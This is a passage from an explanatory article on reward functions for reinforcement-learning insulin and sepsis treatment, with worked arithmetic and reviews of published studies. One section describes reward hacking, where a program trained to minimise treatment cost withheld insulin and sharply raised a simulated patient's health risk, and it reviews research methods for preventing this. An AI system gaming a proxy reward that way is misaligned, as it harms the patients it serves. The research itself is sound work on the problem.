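Time in range is even less reliable when runs end early. In their first experiments, Viroonluecha and colleagues stopped each run when glucose left the range of 70 to 350 mg/dL. Programs trained on the negative risk reward with a termination penalty lasted an average of only 36 to 67 minutes before glucose fell too low. They still scored 92% to 95% time in range, because only the last reading was out of range. Programs that earned a point per reading lasted about four to ten hours with one of the two learning methods, but scored only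 42% to 58%. Ranking these programs by time in range would have placed the ones that gave too much insulin at the top.

These experiments had problems besides the reward. With the other learning method, even programs that earned a point per reading lasted only 39 minutes to a little over two hours, although they gained nothing by ending early. Insulin acts slowly, so a program that doses every three minutes may give several more doses before the first one has a visible effect. The researchers got useful policies only after they made the program wait longer between decisions, gave it a memory and widened the limits at which a run ended.

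### Zone rewards that charge for insulin

The Magni reward has no term for the amount of insulin, and Fox and colleagues acknowledge that it could encourage excessive use. *On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing* (Basu, Legault and colleagues, 2023) introduces a *zone reward* with such a term. It gives 10 points for a reading between 100 and 150 mg/dL. It subtracts 1 point when glucose is below 100 and not clearly rising, or above 150 and rising. If glucose leaves the range of 70 to 200, it subtracts 100 points and the run ends. It also subtracts 0.1 × dose². This penalty is 0.1 points for one unit and 2.5 for five, the largest dose, so it favours several small doses over one large one. But even 2.5 points is only a quarter of the reward for one reading in the target zone.

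Basu and colleagues trained three programs on this reward, using one virtual patient, no sensor noise and doses of 0 to 5 units. The first received only the current glucose reading. It gave a small dose at every step, and the insulin accumulated and eventually caused hypoglycaemia. The second also received its last 15 doses, but it often overdosed after meals and also ended runs in hypoglycaemia. The third received an estimate of the insulin still active in the body. It gave either the smallest dose or none, and never ended a test run in hypoglycaemia.

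The second and third programs received about the same return. The reward could not distinguish them because it gives the same 100-point penalty for 69 mg/dL as for 201 mg/dL, although the low is much more urgent. Using information about earlier doses in a particular way prevented hypoglycaemia, but Basu and colleagues caution that they observed this behaviour and do not guarantee it.

Wang and Gu (2024), in *An Improved Strategy for Blood Glucose Control Using Multi-Step Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reused the reward and the modified simulator. Their best program kept glucose in the target range for 85.6% of the test time, but almost every run ended because a meal pushed glucose above 200, which the simulator counts as death. The program still gave mostly the smallest dose, which Wang and Gu attribute partly to the reward's penalty for using insulin. They also suspect that even the largest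 available dose could not have controlled glucose after a big meal.

### Current rewards

Researchers have not agreed on a standard glucose reward. *Diabetes Lifestyle Medicine Treatment Assistance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses the negative Magni risk. Frost and colleagues combine this risk with penalties for extreme values. They also report how many runs ended early alongside time in range, which exposes the kind of false success described above.

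Sarkar (2026), in *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control*, uses a positive reward of 10 × (100 − risk), with the older risk function, and replaces it with −15,000 when glucose is at or below 39 mg/dL. This removes the incentive to end a run, but the reward drops abruptly at that threshold. At 40 mg/dL, already a severe low, a program still receives about 636 of a possible 1,000 points.

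The reward in *Provable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Structured Cyclic MDPs* (2026) subtracts three points for time below 70 mg/dL, two for the same time above 250, and one for the same time between 180 and 250. It therefore penalizes an hour at 20 mg/dL the same as an hour at 69. The night step lasts eight hours, and the formula estimates the time in each band by interpolating between the first and last readings. If a real patient's glucose dropped at 3 a.m. and recovered by morning, the reward would not reflect the drop.

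Some newer programs advise people on what to do as well as how much insulin to take, so their rewards include more terms. *GUIDE* (Khamesian, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) adds up six, for glucose, meals, insulin, sleep, stability and repeated actions. For each reading, the glucose term subtracts 7 points per mg/dL below 70 and 2 per mg/dL above 180, and it reaches 100 points at 125 mg/dL. It sums twelve readings an hour, so an hour at 125 mg/dL adds 1,200 points, which more than offsets the 840 lost in an hour at 60.

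The other terms are many small rules, such as a penalty for eating again too soon. The designers capped each rule to keep a program from exploiting it, and they intended glucose to dominate the reward. But the coefficients for the insulin rules run from 10 to 2,000 and the coefficient for repeated actions is 1,000, so whether glucose dominates depends on the caps.

In tests on models of 25 real patients, the best program reached 85.5% time in range, and with every trained program, glucose was below 70 mg/dL less than 1% of the time. Random advice reached 61.8% time in range in the same models, with glucose below 70 mg/dL 5.9% of the time, which suggests that the simulated task was fairly forgiving. The tests assumed that people follow every recommendation exactly.

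### What a good glucose reward leaves out

The evidence that good glucose control prevents long-term complications in type 1 diabetes comes from years of follow-up. El Khatib and Russell (2010) cite the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial for the importance of keeping HbA1c, the measure of average glucose, close to normal. A ten-day simulation is too short to include eye or kidney complications, and discounting would give them almost no weight even in a longer one. At γ = 0.99 per five-minute step, a reading 24 hours ahead counts for about 6% as much as a current reading. The designer therefore has to assume that better glucose this week means better health in 20 years, and the ACCORD trial showed that this assumption can fail for survival in type 2 diabetes.

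Fox and colleagues' reward has no term for the burden on the patient of estimating carbohydrates at every meal. Their program achieved a median risk of 4.2 with meal announcements and 6.5 without them, so the reward favours announcements. To account for patient burden, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) add a penalty for overly frequent interventions in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Someone still has to decide how many interruptions are worth a given improvement in glucose.

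The Magni function penalizes severe lows heavily, but rare ones can still go unnoticed in an average over many days. When Fox and colleagues chose the version of each program with the lowest average risk in validation, nearly a fifth of test runs ended in catastrophic failure. The rate fell to 0.07% when, before choosing, they excluded versions that had let glucose leave the range of 30 to 1,000 mg/dL.

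Finding the remaining failures took a lot of testing. The programs that had been adapted to new patients failed in 20 of 9,000 ten-day runs, but a smaller test covering more than 12 years of simulated time showed no failures. At the rate found in the larger test, each patient would have about an 8% chance of at least one failure over a year, though real patients would often prevent it by eating sugar.

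Designers have begun to address rare episodes of low blood sugar directly. *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery* describes a controller that plans for bad outcomes as well as the average one, though the paper calls the terms in the controller's objective "algorithmic penalties rather than clinical guarantees". Kwon and colleagues found that programs that met safety limits on their training patients often violated them on new ones. They added a separate check that predicts the effect of each likely dose and steers the program away from dangerous ones. Below 60 mg/dL, the check blocks all insulin and recommends sugar, regardless of the program's predicted return.

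## What happens when the reward counts cost instead of health?

The glucose rewards described so far were all meant to measure health. In 2022, Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt instead trained a program to choose insulin doses for a simulated diabetes patient using a reward that penalized the cost of treatment. They then scored the finished policy on the patient's health risk, which was not used in training. Treatment cost less, but the patient's health risk increased.

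The task has since become a standard test for reward hacking, usually alongside simulations of motorway traffic and pandemic lockdowns. The failure is easy to measure because researchers know both the proxy reward and the true one. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) describe the proxy as the cost of insulin and hospital visits, and the true reward as the negative Magni risk. One run lasts 20 days, with a decision every five minutes, or 5,760 decisions in total.

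Pan and colleagues distinguished three ways a reward can be wrong. A *misweighted* reward contains the right objectives in the wrong proportions, like the weighted sum in which small glucose gains outweighed deaths. A reward with an *ontological* error uses different or incomplete measurements to represent the goal. A reward with an error of *scope* judges behaviour over too limited a domain, like the night-time glucose reward that used only the first and last readings. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, class the error in the glucose task as ontological because the proxy reward contains only costs and the true reward only health risk.

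Pan and colleagues also varied the programs' capability by changing the model's size, how finely it could adjust its actions, the amount of noise in its observations and its training time. More capable programs often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In some cases, the behaviour changed abruptly at a certain level of capability, and the true reward fell sharply. A safe result from a small or briefly trained program is therefore weak evidence that a stronger one trained on the same reward will be safe.

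### Reward hacking as a broken correlation

A definition of reward hacking has to exclude rewards that were never plausible. A program rewarded for harming patients will harm them, but nobody would call that exploiting a proxy. The definition also needs a threshold for how bad the result must be. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) meets both requirements by comparison with a *reference policy*, an existing way of acting such as a standard insulin controller.

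Under their definition, a proxy must correlate with the true reward in the situations that the reference policy produces. Let P be the proxy reward at one step and R the true reward. As the reference policy treats the patient, both vary around their averages, P̄ and R̄, with standard deviations σ_P and σ_R. The correlation is

r = average of [(P − P̄)/σ_P × (R − R̄)/σ_R]

and it must be greater than zero. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π, optimized for the proxy, earns less true reward than the reference policy:

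J(π, R) < J(ref, R)

Here J is the average reward per step, with later steps discounted.

The traffic simulation shows how such a correlation can break. When cars drive normally, higher average speed is correlated with shorter commutes. A program controlling a few of the cars raised the average speed by blocking the on-ramp, so traffic already on the motorway flowed freely while no other cars could join it.

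Laidlaw and colleagues found that the proxy correlated positively with the true reward in the glucose task too, so lower costs went with lower health risk. This is probably because badly controlled glucose leads to expensive hospital visits, so under ordinary treatment lower-cost days tend to be healthier. A program that saves money by withholding insulin breaks that link. The drug 546C88 similarly broke the link between higher blood pressure and survival in septic shock.

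This definition is much less strict for a proxy than the Prentice criterion is for a surrogate. A surrogate that meets the Prentice criterion captures the treatment's whole effect on the outcome, whereas a proxy can correlate with the true reward in ordinary use and still fail badly under optimization. The threshold for reward hacking also depends on the reference policy. If that policy gives poor care, a program that gives only slightly better care would not count as a case of reward hacking.

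### Keeping the patient in familiar states

The correlation says nothing about situations that the reference policy never reaches. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty when a program moves away from the usual ones. They compare *occupancy measures*. A policy's occupancy measure, μ, gives the share of time that the policy spends in each combination of state and action, again with later time discounted. The difference between two policies is the chi-squared divergence:

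χ² = average, over what π visits, of [μ_π/μ_ref − 1]

Suppose that under the reference policy glucose is in range 90% of the time, high 9% of the time and dangerously high 1% of the time. Under a new policy the shares are 50%, 20% and 30%. Ignoring actions, the divergence is

0.5²/0.9 + 0.2²/0.09 + 0.3²/0.01 − 1 ≈ 8.7

Almost all of it comes from the dangerously high readings, which are 30 times as common as before.

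Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this divergence limits how much harm a proxy can hide:

(gain in R)/σ_R ≥ (1/r) × [(gain in P)/σ_P − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are measured against the reference policy. If the correlation is 0.9 and a policy raises the proxy by one standard deviation, then with a χ² of 1 the true reward must rise by at least 0.63 standard deviations. With a χ² of 8.7, the lower bound is −0.32, so the policy may be worse for the patient than the reference. There is no guarantee if the new policy reaches a state that never occurs under the reference policy.

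To keep the right-hand side high, the program maximizes

J(π, P) − λ√χ², with λ = σ_P√(1 − r²)

A perfect proxy (r = 1) needs no penalty, and a weaker correlation calls for a larger one.

The more common method, standard in training chatbots, penalizes differences between the action probabilities of the new policy and the reference policy in each state. Suppose the reference policy gives a small fixed dose of insulin at half of all steps and the new policy gives it at 45% of them. The two are hard to tell apart at any single step, but over a day of 288 steps the new policy gives about 130 doses instead of 144. In a patient who makes no insulin, the shortfall pushes glucose up. The penalty on actions stays small, while a penalty on occupancy grows as glucose rises. Laidlaw and colleagues show this pattern in the glucose task, where a policy that gave only slightly less insulin led to glucose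 far outside the healthy range.

They also prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can give a guarantee like the one above. For a chatbot that writes a single reply, the two penalties are equivalent, which may explain why the common method works there.

The table gives their glucose results, each the median of five training runs at the best penalty strength. The last column is the total divided by 5,760 steps, assuming the total is a plain sum over a full run.

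| Policy | True reward (thousands) | Average risk per step |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on cost, no penalty | −599.0 | 104 |
| Reference policy | −72.6 | 12.6 |
| Trained on cost, penalty on actions | −74.8 | 13.0 |
| Trained on cost, penalty on states | −54.7 | 9.5 |
| Trained on cost, penalty on states and actions | −47.6 | 8.3 |
| Trained on health risk itself | −43.4 | 7.5 |

Without a penalty, the program exposed the patient to about eight times the risk of the reference policy. The Magni formula assigns a risk of 104 to a glucose of about 640 mg/dL, which is a medical emergency. The penalty on actions prevented this increase in risk but did not improve on the reference policy. The penalty on states and actions closed 86% of the gap between the reference policy and a program trained on health risk, even though its reward still counted only money.

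When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment, the penalty on states and actions cut the cost score from 118 to 68 and the total risk from 79,700 to 49,700. In this simulation, the program could both save money and protect the patient as long as it stayed close to the reference policy.

### Repairing the reward with comparisons

A penalty leaves the faulty reward in place. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues change the reward itself by adding a correction, g, which a neural network learns:

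repaired reward = proxy reward + g

In each round, a program trains on the current version of the reward. A judge then compares stretches of its treatment with those from a reference policy and picks the better one in each pair. The network adjusts g until the repaired reward agrees with these choices.

Many corrections would fit the same choices, so the method restricts them in two ways. Where the original reward already ranks a pair correctly, training keeps g close to zero. Where the ranking is wrong, training keeps g close to zero for the better treatment, so the correction mostly lowers the reward for the worse one. This suits proxies that score bad behaviour too highly. The cost reward also scores good treatment too low when it is expensive, but the method still worked in the glucose task.

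Each round used 39 stretches of almost a week from each policy, giving 39 × 39 = 1,521 comparisons. After two rounds (3,042 comparisons), the repaired reward produced better treatment than the alternatives, which included learning a reward from scratch and using the original reward with an occupancy penalty. In nine repetitions of the experiment, it was significantly better than each competing way of learning from comparisons in at least one round, and none was significantly better than it.

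The judge in these experiments was a formula. It knew the true reward and preferred treatment A to treatment B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(G_A − G_B))

where G is the return under the true reward. On the Magni scale this judge hardly ever errs. If two weeks of treatment differ in risk by a constant 0.05 points, their discounted returns differ by 5 points, and the judge picks the better week 99.3% of the time. No doctor could distinguish two glucose records that finely. Because the discount factor is 0.99 per step, the first day also carries about 94% of the weight in judging a week. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did test noisier choices in a simple game about watering tomatoes, where performance fell once the judge became about as unreliable as if every difference were half as large.

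The repair also had a limit related to training time, similar to Pan and colleagues' finding. New programs trained from scratch on the repaired glucose reward came close to the best achievable result, but their performance deteriorated when training went on for much longer. The comparisons had corrected the faults that earlier programs exploited, but programs that trained longer apparently found others. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advise training a new program for no longer than the programs used during the repair were trained.

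### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

Liu and colleagues neither trust the proxy nor try to correct it. They consider every possible true reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy, and train the program to do as well as possible under the worst of them. With the proxy rescaled to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one under the reference policy, the program maximizes

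r × E − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − E²)

where E is the program's average proxy reward. The formula resembles the one from Laidlaw and colleagues, but the penalty is smaller when a departure from the reference policy also raises the proxy.

In the glucose task this barely changed the result on the known true reward, which was −48,200 compared with −49,700 for the earlier method. It made a much larger difference on the worst plausible reward, raising the score from −27.54 to −1.71. (These scores are in standard deviations, and the reference policy scores zero.) Much of that gain came from better estimation. Both methods use a neural network to estimate how much more often the new policy visits each state than the reference policy does, and Liu and colleagues found that the original version of the earlier method had trained this network too little. Training it longer raised the earlier method's worst-case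 score to −8.79 and its true reward to −48,300, close to the new method's true reward.

The results depend on r, which can't be known when the true reward is unknown. Liu and colleagues therefore trained both methods at nine assumed values of r. The table shows the true reward in thousands, compared with −79.7 for the reference policy.

| Assumed r | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
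|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust method | −169.3 | −150.2 | −118.3 | −113.5 | −125.1 | −95.9 | −51.7 | −33.3 | −48.2 |
| Occupancy penalty | −90.2 | −88.1 | −79.1 | −72.2 | −94.4 | −68.0 | −71.6 | −53.5 | −50.9 |

At six of the nine values, the robust method did worse than the reference policy, which is reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. This is surprising because a low r means less trust in the proxy and should keep the program close to the reference. Copying the reference policy would give a worst-case score of zero, so a program that fully maximized the formula could never score lower. All nine programs scored below zero, so the training failed to find the best policy under the formula, perhaps because the network estimated the occupancy ratios badly. Liu and colleagues suspect that the network misses rare states in this task.

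Liu and colleagues chose r = 0.9 without using the true reward, because it gave the best worst-case score. But a higher r allows fewer possible rewards, which tends to make the worst of them less bad, so this way of choosing r favours trusting the proxy. Here it led to a good policy. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r, and suggest estimating it from a sample of situations where the true reward has been measured.

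### From the benchmark to patients

The cost reward was deliberately flawed. Hospitals and insurers have reasons to save money, but a doctor who saw the resulting glucose readings would immediately reject the policy. The harm from tight glucose control was much harder to see, and it took a trial of 6,104 patients to reveal it. A method that succeeds in the glucose task can prevent an obvious error, but this is weaker evidence that it would prevent a subtle one.

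Researchers also know the true reward in the benchmark, and Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the penalty strength that scored highest on it. Liu and colleagues point out that nobody could choose the strength this way when the true reward is unknown. The results therefore show how well the penalty can work when it is tuned correctly. In Liu and colleagues' table, policies trained with the same penalty at other strengths did worse than the reference policy.

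The "true" reward, the Magni score, is itself a surrogate for later complications, and its average can hide rare episodes of severely low glucose. Human judges would not necessarily correct for this, because a doctor who compares two weeks of glucose readings sees the same surrogate and cannot see kidney damage 20 years later. When professional organizations recommended tight glucose control in intensive care, many doctors would presumably have preferred the readings of the tight-control group in the NICE-SUGAR trial, in which more patients died.

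A penalty for leaving familiar states also needs a reference policy that is already safe. The insulin dosing benchmark has one, which imitates a conventional controller. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain that when the reference is poor, a strong penalty keeps the program close to bad treatment, while a weak one lets it exploit the reward. Their method uses the reference only for comparison, and it worked about as well with a randomly initialized policy as the reference. But it requires observing treatment by programs trained on a reward that is still faulty, which is harmless in a simulator but unacceptable in a hospital.

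For sepsis, the obvious reference policy is the behaviour policy, the varied practice of the doctors in the records. Programs that learn from records often stay close to it already, because the data contain little about other treatments. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that this lack of data is a different problem from a wrong reward, although the remedy looks similar. Their method runs the new policy to see which states it reaches. With hospital records alone, researchers would have to estimate those states for a policy that nobody has tried, and confounding could distort the estimate.

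## Do lab-value rewards for sepsis track recovery?

Many sepsis researchers combine a terminal reward for survival with intermediate rewards based on the SOFA score and blood lactate. Later papers have often reused the version from Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, who trained a program on 17,898 patients from MIMIC-III. After each four-hour step, the program receives

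r = −0.025 × [SOFA unchanged and above 0] − 0.125 × (change in SOFA) − 2 × tanh(change in lactate)

The square bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. At the end of the record, the program receives +15 if the patient survived the intensive-care stay and −15 if not.

The tanh function is close to its input for small changes and levels off at 1 or −1 for large ones, so no change in lactate can add or subtract more than 2 points. Raghu and colleagues used it because they wanted to keep the intermediate rewards from outweighing the terminal one, and because the largest changes in lactate were far bigger than the average change. They chose the three coefficients after trying several sets.

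### One formula, many coefficients

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the same kinds of reward term with two-hour steps. They subtract 0.1 for every point of the current SOFA score, 1 for every point it rises, and 2 × tanh of the change in lactate, with a terminal reward of ±25. Their printed formula subtracts the new lactate value from itself, which is presumably a misprint. Xu, Perera and colleagues (2025), in *medDreamer*, keep Raghu and colleagues' form and describe the weights only as constants set by clinicians. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) keeps the form and the terminal reward of ±15, and subtracts another 10 points for violating sepsis guidelines.

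*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tests a reward variant whose first term applies tanh to the number of failing organs. One failing organ gives 76% of the maximum penalty and two give 96%, so this term barely distinguishes two failing organs from five.

The coefficients can decide whether the same care counts as good or bad. The table applies two of the formulas to the invented patient from the first section, whose lactate fell while her SOFA score rose. (The papers do not contain this arithmetic or the other worked examples below.)

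| Hours | Change in SOFA | Change in lactate (mmol/L) | Reward, Raghu and colleagues | Reward, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | +1 | −0.7 | +1.1 | −0.5 |
| 4–8 | +2 | −0.6 | +0.8 | −1.7 |
| 8–12 | −1 | −0.6 | +1.2 | +1.1 |
| Total | +2 | −1.9 | +3.1 | −1.1 |

The same treatment looks like a success under the 2017 coefficients, because lactate determines the result, and like a failure under the 2022 coefficients, because SOFA outweighs lactate.

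### What a change in lactate is worth

If lactate rises by 1 mmol/L, Raghu and colleagues' formula subtracts 2 × tanh(1), or about 1.52 points, from the reward. A one-point rise in SOFA subtracts 0.125. The lactate penalty is therefore about the same as the penalty for a 12-point rise in SOFA, which is half the scale and could mean that a patient with no organ failure now has three failed organs.

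The terminal rewards for survival and death are 30 points apart. Ignoring discounting, a 1 mmol/L rise in lactate therefore counts as much as a 5-percentage-point increase in the risk of death. The paper gives no clinical evidence for either trade-off and explains the coefficients as a way to limit the size of the intermediate rewards.

The cap also makes the reward depend on how often someone measures lactate and on the length of the time step, even when the patient's recovery is the same. Suppose lactate falls steadily by 4 mmol/L over 16 hours. If the record shows four drops of 1, the patient earns 6.1 points. If it shows a single drop of 4 because no test was run in between, the patient earns 2.0. Tan and colleagues, like many researchers, fill gaps by carrying the last value forward, which turns a gradual fall into a sudden one. Shorter steps raise the reward. With hourly readings and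 one-hour steps, the same fall earns 7.8.

### Earning points from a round trip

Now suppose lactate jumps from 2 to 6 mmol/L in one step and then falls by 1 in each of the next four. It ends where it began, but the rewards do not cancel:

−2 × tanh(4) + 4 × 2 × tanh(1) ≈ −2.0 + 6.1 = +4.1

This total is undiscounted and excludes the SOFA terms. The cap limits the penalty for the jump, while each small improvement earns close to full value. The reverse course, four rises of 1 followed by a sudden drop of 4, loses 4.1 points.

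Each reward is small compared with the terminal reward, as Raghu and colleagues intended, but their sum is not. In their cohort, 2,315 of the 17,898 patients (12.9%) died. Saving all of them would raise the average terminal reward by 0.129 × 30, or 3.9 points, which is less than this round trip adds for one patient.

A theorem about *reward shaping*, the practice of adding intermediate rewards to speed up learning, explains the fault. Let Φ (phi) be any function that assigns a number, called the potential, to each patient state. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a designer can add

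γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ without changing which policy is best. Over a record of T steps, the discounted additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The program cannot change the starting state, so Φ(s₀) does not affect its choices. If the designer also sets the potential to zero at the end of every record, the sum of the additions cannot favour one treatment over another. The additions only give earlier hints about which treatments lead to the terminal reward.

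Under potential-based shaping, two courses of equal length that start and end in the same state must receive the same total reward. Raghu and colleagues' lactate term breaks this rule. It gives 4.1 points to the patient whose lactate leaves 2 mmol/L and returns to it over five steps, but zero to a patient whose lactate stays at 2 mmol/L throughout. Discounting does not explain the gap, because the totals are still 3.9 and zero with γ = 0.99. No potential function can produce these rewards, so the theorem's guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy does not apply.

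The small penalty for an unchanged SOFA score has a similar flaw. A patient whose score stays at 10 for two steps receives a total penalty of 0.05, while one whose score rises from 10 to 11 and then returns to 10 receives no net penalty.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse result, that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look best in some tasks, though not necessarily in all. To exploit the lactate term, a program would have to raise lactate sharply and then lower it slowly, and fluids and vasopressors may not give it that much control. A program that learns only from records also cannot experiment to learn how to do this. None of the papers above reports a policy that exploits the term this way.

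The formula can distort what a program learns even when the program doesn't exploit it. Patients in shock can naturally have a sudden crisis followed by a slow recovery. The treatment before the crisis loses at most 2 points for the rise in lactate, whether lactate jumps by 4 or by 10, and the treatment during the recovery gains 1.5 points per step. A dose that occasionally causes a crisis would therefore look less dangerous than it is.

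A designer could keep the cap and remove the fault by applying tanh to the lactate level, using the result as a potential, and rewarding its discounted change. *medR* (Xu and colleagues) builds its reward from potential functions of SOFA, lactate and other measurements. *TECM* (2025), on heparin for sepsis after surgery, rewards the plain fall in SOFA at each step and gives −15 at the step before death. Without discounting, these falls add up to the first score minus the last, so a score that changes and then returns to its starting value adds nothing to the total. But the total still depends on the last score, so the reward favours ending with a low SOFA score for its own sake.

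The theorem compares only the best possible policies, but a program with limited data may not find the best one under either reward. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the classical guarantee also requires a potential that stays fixed during training, and examines whether such guarantees still hold under common features of modern systems, such as reward rescaling.

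### When treatment raises the score

The SOFA score has a different problem, because part of it measures what doctors do. In the original score, a mean arterial pressure below 70 mmHg earns one cardiovascular point, but once the patient receives norepinephrine, the dose determines the points. *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score* explains that even an hour's infusion well below 0.1 µg/kg/min scores 3 points, and a dose above 0.1 scores 4. Starting norepinephrine for low blood pressure therefore raises the cardiovascular score from 1 to at least 3, even if the drug works.

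The invented patient's SOFA score rose from 8 to 10 in the time step when doctors started norepinephrine at 0.10 µg/kg/min. The drug alone accounts for both points, even though giving it followed the guidelines.

Used as a reward, the rule penalizes treatment with norepinephrine, though it makes sense as a description of illness, since a patient who needs the drug to reach 65 mmHg is sicker than one who reaches it unaided. Under Raghu and colleagues' coefficients, the penalty is only 0.25 points, which a fall of 0.13 mmol/L in lactate would offset, and it is reversed when the drug stops. Under Wang and colleagues' coefficients, the penalty is 2 points at the start, plus 0.2 for every further step on the drug. Stopping the drug reverses the 2 points but not the 0.2-point penalties.

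*Association of Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) components with mortality* found that, in Finnish intensive-care data, high cardiovascular scores carried a lower risk of death than high scores for other organs. A reward based on the total SOFA score ignores this difference. The paper also cites earlier studies in which the change in SOFA over time was the most reliable predictor of death, which supports basing the reward on that change. But a program could lower the score simply by withholding vasopressors, because their use raises the cardiovascular score.

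In *MedGym*, a sepsis simulator from Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), the reward is the negative of a smoothed SOFA score minus a separate penalty for vasopressors. The cardiovascular part of the score depends only on the vasopressor dose, and the simulator does not model blood pressure. The reward therefore penalizes vasopressors twice and has no direct term for the low blood pressure they are meant to correct. A patient in untreated shock gets the best possible cardiovascular score. The designers added the separate penalty to discourage needlessly aggressive treatment, but it applies equally when the patient needs the drug.

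SOFA-2, a revision published in 2025, reduces the penalty but doesn't remove it. According to *Prognostic discrimination of SOFA-2 vs. SOFA-1*, SOFA-2 counts a drug only after at least an hour of continuous infusion. It gives 2 points for dopamine alone at doses up to 20 µg/kg/min, whereas the original score gives 4 points for doses above 15. A patient who starts dopamine for low blood pressure still goes from 1 point to 2.

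*External validation of a modified cardiovascular sequential organ failure assessment score* tested another proposed revision, which gives one point for either low blood pressure or a low vasopressor dose. Starting a small dose would then add nothing to the score if the patient's blood pressure was already low. But the highest cardiovascular score in this version requires a lactate of at least 4 mmol/L, so a reward that combined it with a lactate term would count lactate twice.

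Vasopressors can also affect the lactate term directly. Epinephrine makes the body produce more lactate even when the tissues have enough oxygen, so lactate may rise while the circulation improves. Most sepsis programs cannot switch to another drug when this happens. Tan and colleagues, for example, convert five vasopressors into equivalent doses of norepinephrine, so a penalty caused by epinephrine would count against vasopressors in general.

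Some designers leave lactate out of the reward and set a safety limit on it instead. *MedGym* counts a violation when lactate reaches 4 mmol/L, while *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026), which has a similar SOFA reward, sets the limit at 8.5 mmol/L. A limit removes the incentive to keep lowering lactate, but designers still have to choose the threshold.

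### Rewarding a lower predicted risk of death

Instead of choosing weights by hand, a designer can let a statistical model combine the measurements. Peng, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, first trained a neural network to predict the probability of death, f, from a patient's current measurements. Their reward is the fall in the log-odds of death over one step:

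r = log[f / (1 − f)] − log[f′ / (1 − f′)]

where f′ is the prediction at the next step. They used log-odds because the probabilities themselves varied little.

This reward avoids the round-trip fault because it is the change in a potential, so without discounting it adds up to the first log-odds minus the last. But Peng and colleagues had no separate reward for survival, so the potential became the goal. Their program learned to leave patients with a low predicted risk of death, whether or not they lived. They chose this goal because they could not reliably evaluate policies on mortality itself.

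Log-odds also give surprising weight to small risks:

| Predicted risk of death | Deaths avoided per 100 patients | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| From 50% to 40% | 10 | 0.41 |
| From 20% to 10% | 10 | 0.81 |
| From 2% to 1% | 1 | 0.70 |

A lab-value reward can be larger for a small improvement in a patient who was likely to survive anyway than for a large improvement in a patient close to death.

The reward also depends on the accuracy of the predictor, which was 73.1% in testing. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of patients in the test, because a model that always predicted survival would be right for 88% of the cohort. Confounding can also affect the predictor. Peng and colleagues' list of patient attributes includes vasopressor dose and the SOFA score. If the network used them, it probably learned that patients on vasopressors die more often, and the reward would again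 penalize starting the drug.

However, the deep-learning program that Peng and colleagues trained on this reward chose the highest dose of both fluids and vasopressors 3.8 times as often as doctors did. They warned that such recommendations might come from errors in the neural network, so the reward is not the only possible cause.

### Changing the reward changes the treatment

In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues tested how much the choice of reward matters. They trained the same type of program on 7,956 sepsis patients, with one-hour steps and a mortality-odds reward like Peng and colleagues'. They then replaced that reward with a long-term one based on how long patients lived and, for those who lived at least a year, their SOFA score at the end of the stay. A constant, C, set the balance between the two.

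With every value of C tested, the program gave high fluid doses more often than under the original reward. At C = 100 it chose the highest fluid dose 40% of the time, compared with about 13% under the original reward and 10% for doctors. The policies also differed considerably across values of C and varied more between training runs that differed only in their random starting point.

The long-term formula may have contributed to these results. As printed, it gives a patient who lives at least a year

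log(1 + (24 − final SOFA) / C)

and a patient who dies earlier log(1 + years survived). At C = 100, someone who leaves hospital with a SOFA score of 4 and lives for many years earns 0.18, while someone who dies after six months earns 0.41. Lu and colleagues say that large values of C make survival time all that matters, so either the printed formula contains an error or the program learned from a reward that often ranked death above survival.

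The comparison had other weaknesses. Lu and colleagues chose among training runs differently for the two kinds of reward, because their usual evaluation method did not work for the long-term one. Choices unrelated to the reward also had large effects. Under the original reward, the program gave vasopressors in 60% of hours, while doctors gave them in 16%. The program's rate rose to 77% when the researchers used a different but equally reasonable type of network to summarize the patient's history, and to 100% when they left past treatment out of that history. The experiment shows that a plausible change of reward can change the treatment, but not which reward is better for patients.

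### Do higher returns go with better recovery?

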